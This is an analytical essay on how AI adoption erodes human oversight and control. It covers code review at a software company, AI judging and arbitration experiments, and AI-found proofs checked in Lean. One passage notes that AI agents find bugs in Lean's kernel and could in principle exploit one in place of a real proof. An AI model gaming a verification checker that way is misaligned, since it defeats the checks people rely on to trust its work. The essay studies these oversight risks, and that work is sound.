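If officials check a random 2,000 of the agency's 200,000 files each day, and 5% of all files contain a serious mistake, their sample will nearly always show a rate between 4% and 6%. They would know fairly accurately how the system was performing and could demand changes to it. But 10,000 people a day would still get a file with a serious mistake, and the officials would find only about 100 of those mistakes. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. If one file in 10,000 contained a grotesque error, the agency would send out 20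 such files a day, and the officials would find about one every five days.

The officials' leverage shrinks even more than their knowledge. When they read every file, a walkout would have stopped the agency. Now it would stop 1% of the work, and management might decide to do without the sample for a while. A law that required an official's signature on every file would restore their power to stop the work, but each official would have to sign 2,000 files a day, which allows about 14 seconds per file in an eight-hour day.

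A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company that handed some of its work to AI. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set out to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By the end of the study, the volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

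A human still looked at two thirds of the changes, far more than 1%. Less human review seems to have done the company no harm so far. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and the researchers found no sudden drop in quality, although they warn that their measures would miss slower damage. If AI review is as good as human review, the customers have lost nothing, but the reviewers have still become less necessary.

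### Illustration: human-run organisations with faster rivals

This second illustration is also a simplification. Suppose some organisations are run by people and others by AI, and the AI-run ones grow faster by a constant yearly rate d. If human-run organisations start with a share s₀ of the total, their share after t years is

s(t) = s₀ / (s₀ + (1 − s₀)e^(dt))

The formula can be rewritten using the ratio of AI-run to human-run activity, which is one to nine when the human-run share is 90%. Over t years, the faster growth of AI-run activity multiplies that ratio by e^(dt). If d is 0.05, roughly a five-point advantage in yearly growth, the ratio is about 4.5 times larger after thirty years, or one to two. If d is 0.20, it is about 400 times larger, or 45 to one.

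| Yearly growth advantage (d) | Human-run share after 30 years | Years until the share falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 84% | 122 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 44 |
| 0.10 | 31% | 22 |
| 0.20 | 2% | 11 |

Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to use AI will eventually lose their place to those who do not. In this model, that is true for any advantage above zero, but it can take anywhere from eleven years to more than a century. A country could rewrite its laws several times in a century, whereas eleven years is only two or three parliamentary terms. The conclusion therefore depends on how strong the competition is, and Kulveit and colleagues give no figure for that.

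The available evidence does not supply one either. Columbia SIPA (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which companies reported a productivity gain of only 1.8% from AI in 2025. The top row of the table shows what would happen if that were a lasting advantage in yearly growth, but the survey measured a single year's productivity gain at companies that people still ran. At the software company, output per engineer roughly doubled in ten months. He and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold rise to AI, but they chose a company with unusually favourable conditions and measured output by counting code changes, which may not be worth much to customers.

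The advantage is also unlikely to stay constant while AI improves. If it rose steadily from zero to 0.20 over thirty years, the human-run share would end at 31%, the same as with a constant 0.10. The first fifteen years would look reassuring because most of the decline would come later.

The model also leaves out organisations that change from one type to the other. The planning office became close to AI-run without ever losing business to an AI-run rival. If many organisations did the same, people could lose control of the economy faster than the table suggests. But a law that reserved certain work for people could reduce d to zero, which would keep the share at 90%. None of this shows who owns the AI-run organisations, which may matter more than who runs them.

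### Institutions without rivals

The formula explains little about criminal courts or churches. A state has one court system, so a defendant cannot take a criminal case to a faster one, and few believers change their faith because another is more efficient. The formula fits science better, since laboratories race each other to publish, and it partly fits medicine in countries where hospitals compete for patients. It also partly fits commercial law, because companies can often choose in their contracts which country's judges will hear a dispute.

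In courts and public offices, backlogs create some of the pressure to adopt AI that competitors create elsewhere. A backlog grows whenever cases arrive faster than judges can close them, and AI can speed up the arrivals even if the court doesn't use it. People who could not afford to have a lawyer write a claim can have AI draft it for almost nothing. The court then has far more to read, and AI is an obvious way to read it. Something similar happened inside the software company, where AI-written code filled the review queue, and that was enough to make management turn to AI review, even without pressure from a competitor.

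Still, a court with a backlog has other options. The state can hire judges, raise filing fees or limit the length of documents. It can also do nothing. Indian courts have had tens of millions of cases pending for years, and they are still the only courts India has. A company that made its customers wait that long would have gone bankrupt. A backlog makes AI attractive to a court, but the court can refuse AI and still survive.

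Budget pressure has a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to cost less than officials in the long run, even if it is expensive to introduce. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will remove it, while people keep their votes and formal authority. This sounds right for an office that issues parking permits, but it is less convincing for courts, which usually account for a small part of public spending and where many people value human judgement for its own sake.

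Rivalry between states comes closest to market competition. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes a dominant view among scholars of political development that the threat of war pushed states to centralise authority and collect more tax. MacInnes and co-authors, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, conclude that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But the pressure reaches courts, hospitals and universities only indirectly, through the wealth and technology that a state needs to keep up, and it hardly reaches churches.

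The paper also lists control as an incentive for states. Human officials take bribes, build up their own power bases and sometimes refuse orders on principle. AI systems do none of this if their operators can control them. Citizens might welcome less bribery, but a ruler might be at least as glad to have no more refusals. The loss of implicit control would then be the purpose of adopting AI, whereas it would be only a side effect if the aim were to clear a backlog.

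If believers start taking their religious questions to AI, they seem more likely to do so for its patience and understanding than for its efficiency. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about culture in general, point out that most people cannot get unlimited patience and understanding from other people, and that AI can supply both.

### From doing to supervising

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds only a weak link between AI use and the number of employees at large American companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to 2025, with no large-scale drop in headcount. But the work itself has changed at companies that deployed generative AI. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied more than twenty companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing, and found that staff moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Doctors, for instance, correct notes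 that AI has drafted from recordings of visits, and lawyers who used to search through contracts for a clause now review what AI has extracted.

In a survey by BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, nearly half of respondents said they spend more time directing AI than doing the work themselves. Two thirds of regular users said they were more satisfied with their jobs, though 41% also said the mental load had increased. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex mostly by OpenAI employees, found that more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

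It is less clear how much supervising people do. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed engineers over time, and about 80% said they spent less time writing code. The researchers expected many of them to report more time on testing and review, but time on review rose only modestly and time on testing fell. They suggest that engineers may not think of reading AI output as review. It is also possible that engineers don't read it closely, which would match the silent approvals at the software company. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Some developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) spent so much time checking agents that they looked for ways to automate the checking too.

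Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving, and that people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and cockpits in 1983. She called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. But supervising a machine can be a demanding, well-paid job if employers invest in training, as it is for pilots and nuclear plant operators. Armstrong and Shah contrast these workers with people who mind automated equipment in factories, whose jobs often pay less and are harder to fill. They found no consistent effect of AI on the skills that companies required, and think employers have considerable freedom to choose which kind of job they create.

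Supervisors keep their leverage only if the institution cannot operate without their approval. When human reviewers became the bottleneck at the software company, management began sending some changes through AI review with automatic approval, and it did not need anyone's permission to do so. A court that wanted to bypass its judges in the same way would usually need the law changed first.

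## Law: drafting, judging and the right to a human decision

Because courts usually cannot bypass their judges without new legislation, law is on paper the best defended of the four systems.

A single dispute can show where those defences are weak. Suppose the family that applied for planning permission builds its second storey, the new roof leaks, and they refuse to pay the builder's last invoice of $80,000. A statute governs the contract. Lawyers write the claim and the defence, a judge or an arbitrator decides between them, and court officers can seize property if the loser will not pay. By late 2026, AI was drafting or advising somewhere in the world at every stage except enforcement.

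### Drafting the statute

The most ambitious plan for AI in legislation comes from the United Arab Emirates, whose cabinet approved it in April 2025. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, the system would link every federal and local law to the court rulings on it, track the effects of laws in real time and recommend amendments. The cabinet also created a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and hoped the system would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

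The UAE government has since put less weight on speed. Its follow-up white paper ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above faster law and promises human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. UAE Legislation, the government's legal portal, still presents the main benefits, such as cutting the legislative cycle from months to weeks, as future possibilities. The plan has clearly produced an office and a set of principles, but it is harder to say how much law it has produced.

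Ministers seldom write their own bills, so AI drafting mostly replaces civil servants whom few voters could name. The greater risk is that one system would help write the law, measure how well it works and recommend changes. A minister who suspected that a building law was bankrupting small roofers would have to consult the system that had helped draft it. In the United Arab Emirates, human oversight would protect the rulers' wishes more than the public's, because the Federal National Council only advises on bills and the rulers appoint half its members.

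### Filing the claim

The builder's lawyer needs earlier cases about leaking roofs. A language model can supply some in seconds, but it may invent them, and an invented citation looks just like a real one. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations. They became notorious in June 2023, when a federal court in New York fined lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT in a case against the airline Avianca.

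Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill.

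The list includes only people whom courts caught, so it grows when more lawyers use AI and when judges check filings more carefully. It is very small compared with the tens of millions of cases that Americans file each year. Specialist research tools, which look up real documents before they answer, reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found these tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. The study tested them in 2024, and current tools probably do better.

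Invented citations embarrass the profession, but they are poor evidence that lawyers are losing control. They come to light because the other side has every reason to look them up, and it is easy to check whether a case exists. A court rule quoted by UNC Law Library now requires lawyers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Subtler errors are much harder to notice, such as when AI summarises a real case with a slight slant or omits the argument that would have won. As models improve, crude mistakes will become rarer, and lawyers will have less reason to do the checking that might also turn up the subtle ones.

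### On the judge's desk

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Neals had allowed a shareholder lawsuit to go ahead, and Wingate had blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to PYMNTS, both later acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. They told the Senate that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. The rulings had full legal force until the judges withdrew them, because a judge had signed each one.

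Many federal judges have used AI in their work, but most do not use it often. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. A majority had used at least one AI tool. Nearly one in four used AI daily or weekly, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. A third permitted or encouraged it in their chambers, and 20% banned it. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports the researchers' conclusion that AI was "not yet a routine, embedded part" of most judges' decision-making. However, almost four fifths of the sample did not reply, and the survey is now a year old.

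Pakistan has gone further to deal with its backlog of about 2.26 million cases. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, against 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and rulings before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the control group took only the general course.

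In a district where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals did not increase, and an automated comparison, which the researchers checked against two Pakistani lawyers, rated the judgments slightly better. The result is encouraging but a little hard to believe. If those judges produced the whole gain, they must have closed about 30% more cases on average, yet judges with the training logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. Appeals are also only a rough guide to quality, and it will take years to learn how many judgments higher courts overturn.

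The chat logs are more useful for distinguishing between judges delegating work and delegating authority. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain a point of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, they handed over the substance, asking what the right decision was or having the tool write reasoning or orders with little input from them. The training seems to have led judges to use the tool more for tasks where they had already made up their minds.

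These judges each decide 115 cases a month and spend 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case. A judge who asks JudgeGPT for a decision therefore has little time to weigh the answer carefully, even if they intend to.

### AI as the judge

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran compared language models with real judges by giving both the same case (*Judge AI*, 2026, first posted in January 2025). The case was a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was remorseful in some versions and mocked the court in others. The precedent supported the conviction in half the versions and undermined it in the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

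GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only 40% of the judges did. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so that percentage is based on only a handful of people. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

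Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, and a much duller case. A woman is badly hurt in an accident in a friend's car, and the court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. Judges in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the accident happened. Judges in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both friends lived.

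GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test gave it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older models that don't reason step by step did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges applied the cap 31% of the time, when the law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they may not have been careless. Posner and Saran suspect that many could not bring themselves to take half a million dollars from a disfigured woman, and note that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps like this one. The judges also departed further from the law under South Dakota's looser test than under Wyoming's fixed rule, and some may have thought the looser test allowed it.

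Legislators who cap damages presumably want them capped, and GPT-5 would carry out their wishes far more faithfully than the judges did, so voters would gain explicit control. But the judges' reluctance is a mild form of the implicit control that the London jury used in 1670, and AI that follows the law every time would remove it. Whether this is a loss depends on the law and on whether one trusts unelected judges to know which laws to soften.

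Posner does not expect AI to replace judges soon. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. His own experiment supports this, because the judges who were swayed by sympathy never mentioned it in their written reasons. That finding also weakens another of his objections, that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, since the same was true of the judges.

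Two hundred runs of one model also lack the variety of two hundred judges. If GPT-5 misread a doctrine, it could make the same mistake in every courtroom at once, whereas judges who disagree give an appeal court something to resolve. In both experiments, the law also more or less dictated the answers. On disputes in general, some older models contradicted themselves on up to half of the questions when researchers repeated them, according to a study that Posner and Saran cite. For cases that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

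Some lawyers would welcome AI in judging. Textualists hold that a law means what its words ordinarily mean, and a program trained on a vast amount of ordinary writing may be a good guide to that meaning. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. Kieffaber (2025) compares Newsom's opinion to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov, and thinks textualists should be glad if machines replace judges. Harari's argument works best under textualism, because if judging consists only of reading words correctly, a better reader has a claim to the job.

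The public is less keen on AI judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally thought AI judges riskier and less acceptable than human ones, though ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, also found that people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. A court's authority rests on acceptance, so this aversion is an obstacle, but perhaps a temporary one. The studies used imaginary cases, and someone who has waited years for a human judge might accept an AI judge if it could hear the case the same day.

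### Arbitration

The builder and the family may never go before a judge, because many building contracts send disputes to arbitration. An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties choose or agree to accept, and the courts will enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. Parties have far more freedom over who hears their dispute than they would in court, so AI could plausibly decide cases in arbitration before it does in court.

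The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle on documents, without witnesses. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) explains the procedure. The parties submit their documents, the AI summarises the case, and the parties comment on the summary. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, then checks the AI's reasoning and certifies the result. The lawyer Sinnott notes that the AI also drafts an award before the human review. The AAA (2025) says in a fact sheet that the AI does not decide cases on its own.

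Letting the parties correct the summary is a good safeguard. If the planning office had done this, the neighbour could have pointed out that its summary left out his kitchen. But the AAA advertises cost savings of 35% or more and time savings of 20–25%, and some of that presumably comes from the arbitrator doing less, so re-examining the case more carefully would reduce the savings.

The AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, Quinn Emanuel reports, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later that year. Agreement may become easier to get because parties can also give it in advance. If the builder's standard contract named the AI arbitrator, the family would probably sign without noticing the clause.

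The start-up behind Arbitrus, a rival product, makes much bolder claims. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, say Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They predict that private AI adjudication "will gradually outcompete standard public judiciaries". They are selling the product, so the forecast deserves some suspicion, but their business plan relies on the competitive pressure that Kulveit describes. Public courts are also a market for legal AI. In September 2026 the AAA's chief executive, a former chief justice of Michigan, agreed to run the judiciary business of the AI company Clio, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

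Private adjudicators still depend on public courts to enforce their decisions, because they have no power to seize property themselves. A Canadian court has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. But Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no glaring mistakes. American courts would find it especially hard to intervene, because they can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and generally not for an ordinary mistake about the law.

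### What the law reserves for people

Constitutions settle who may be a judge. In the United States, the president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. A ruling from anybody else would be void (what J. L. Austin called a "misfire"), even if it were better than the court's own. This rule is hard to get around, but it protects only the deciding role and doesn't stop a judge from signing whatever an AI wrote.

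Judges usually have to give reasons too. American federal judges who try a case without a jury must set out the facts they found and the law they applied, and the European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of a fair trial. This duty used to make judges think, partly because writing is hard. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a decision, find that they can't, and change their minds. AI can write a plausible justification for either side in a minute, so a judge can now meet the duty without thinking the decision through.

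People in the European Union also have a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person consents, but someone who consents can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule by adding a token human signature. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning might one day apply to an official who signs sixty AI drafts a day.

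The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and it covers similar uses in arbitration. These systems are therefore subject to the Act's human-oversight requirement, and developers must help users stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

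*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the chance to appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. It would be a safeguard for the builder, who has $80,000 at stake, but appealing a parking fine costs more than the fine, so the first decision is in practice final.

### How often people overrule the machine

None of these rules can make an official disagree with a computer. The evidence on how often officials disagree is mixed, and most of it comes from older, simpler systems.

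In 2014, Polish job centres began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. Staff had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. In Spain, police officers use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to victims of domestic violence. A 2022 audit by Eticas, a group that examines algorithms, found that officers kept the system's rating about 95% of the time.

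Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, studied bail decisions in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge received a computer's assessment of the person under arrest. The assessment made little overall difference to the decisions. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked members of the public to predict which defendants would reoffend, and also found that machine advice had only a small effect on their answers.

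The 0.58% overruling rate is ambiguous, as the head of planning's approval rate was. But it is low for a crude questionnaire about people's working lives, and the staff's explanations suggest that many had stopped using their own judgment. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, had lawyers present and a judge who could disagree without a supervisor's permission. This is some evidence that judicial independence protects people more than the signature does.

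Judges may find AI drafts harder to reject than the risk scores they ignored. Ignoring a score takes no work, but rejecting a finished judgment means writing another one, and a Pakistani trial judge has 37 minutes for a case. Mehmood and colleagues measured how much AI-written text ended up in judgments, but not how often judges asked JudgeGPT for the right decision and then decided the other way. That figure would be better evidence of whether judges or the AI are deciding cases than a count of how many judges use AI.

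Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year. Hardly any clerks had overridden the scores, but people outside the job centres could still end the system, so under the terms of the argument this was careless delegation rather than displacement.

Courts have a further protection that Polish job centres lacked, because each side pays somebody to find the other's mistakes. Lawyers in the cases, not other judges, caught the false quotations in New Jersey and Mississippi. The builder and the family would read every line of a judgment about their $80,000. This protection is weakest where people cannot afford lawyers, but it could also fail if both sides' lawyers and the judge all use the same model. If the model overlooks a clause in the contract about who pays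 for leaks, nobody may ever mention the clause.

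## Science: discovery, peer review and human understanding

Courts have no good defence against a mistake shared by the judge and both sides' lawyers, but in mathematics a computer program can check every line of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Mathematics is also the science in which AI has advanced furthest, so it is the best place to see what people still do once AI produces the results.

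Research in any field runs in a cycle. People choose a question, find a result, check it, publish it and teach it to students, who then choose questions of their own. Human influence over this cycle means that what people want to know, and what they want to use it for, shapes what researchers work on. It can't mean influence over the answers, since nobody's wishes should affect whether a theorem is true.

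A result becomes part of science only if other researchers accept it and build on it, and no law requires those researchers to be human. Science has no equivalent of the judge's signature that makes a ruling official. A journal can publish a false result and a prize committee can honour it without making it part of science.

### Who finds the results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech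 and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

AI has been solving prominent problems as well as obscure ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

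How much people contribute to these discoveries varies. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI announced in August, the company's model found the arguments and people wrote them up with its help. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did more for *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model proved that it could be lowered, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof. The new exponent is 1.9992, which would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The result matters because researchers had used the old assumption to argue that many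 other problems were hard too.

In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of objects in number theory called class groups. A team of AI agents did the work and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

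### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI can write proofs as code. For example, an author might want to prove that the square of an even number is even, where n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The author has to supply a whole number that gives n² when doubled. That number is 2k², because n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k². If the author supplies k² instead, Lean rejects the proof, because doubling k² gives 2k² rather than 4k². A long proof may contain millions of such steps, and each must follow by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few axioms.

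A small part of the proof assistant Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that no proof counts until it has passed the kernel. This check doesn't require the kernel or the person running it to understand the idea behind the proof. People can therefore trust a result that nobody understands, however long or strange its proof, because they are trusting a small program that they can study.

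Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes.

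A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that code proves a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the faulty version. It is more dangerous to accidentally add a condition that no number can meet, because the statement then becomes trivially true and Lean will accept an empty proof of it.

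Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so there was little doubt about what Alpöge had proved. Other cases are less clear. About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code, but Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. He also discusses a Lean proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. The most intricate definitions describe the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

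Definitions probably matter more for human influence than proofs. Nobody needs to reread a proof once a computer has verified it, but every later theorem is about whatever the definitions describe. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists support a large-scale translation of mathematics into Lean, but they fear that a rushed effort is more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources.

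The kernel can also have bugs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them. An agent could in principle exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has never seen one try unless somebody asked it to. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, and a proof that it is sound, under Breitner's close supervision. AI is therefore helping to build the tools that check AI, but the circularity is limited because the official kernel, which people wrote, checked Claude's proof.

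Checking a long proof also takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, so he depended on the company whose work he was checking. The Riemann proof is even longer, but enough people compiled it themselves that nobody had to rely on the company.

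### Proofs that nobody has read

Lean can verify that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The day after OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra what a key step achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims throughout the paper.

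Because the proof came with Lean code, Moshkovitz could confirm that the conjecture is true without relying on Astra's explanation, though Astra might still mislead her about why it is true. The planning officers were in a worse position, because they checked the AI's draft against the AI's own summary.

Human experts can sometimes come to understand AI proofs. The October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts understood it within two weeks, unlike other recent AI proofs. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. This suggests that at least some of the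 proofs combine human ideas in ways that specialists can follow. By contrast, McBurnett points out that no human has read through Alpöge's 17 million lines, and quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Alpöge's code is not a proof by that definition, but the theorem is just as certain, and other mathematicians can already rely on it. De Toffoli and Duede's account of what proofs are for is more persuasive than their definition. Gwern observes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that when a published human proof turns out to be flawed, the theorem is usually true anyway. If mathematicians keep reaching true conclusions through faulty proofs, they must understand something that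 the written steps don't capture.

Mathematicians use this kind of understanding to decide what to try next. Aaronson expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas behind all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. If people left the understanding and the applications to AI too, they would hear that a theorem was true and how AI had applied it, but they would have little basis for preferring one next question to another.

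In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which means explaining and refereeing results and eventually finding the right proof to replace the first one. People can do this work even if AI always finds the first proof, and it fits the teaching stage of the cycle, whose purpose is for a person to understand something.

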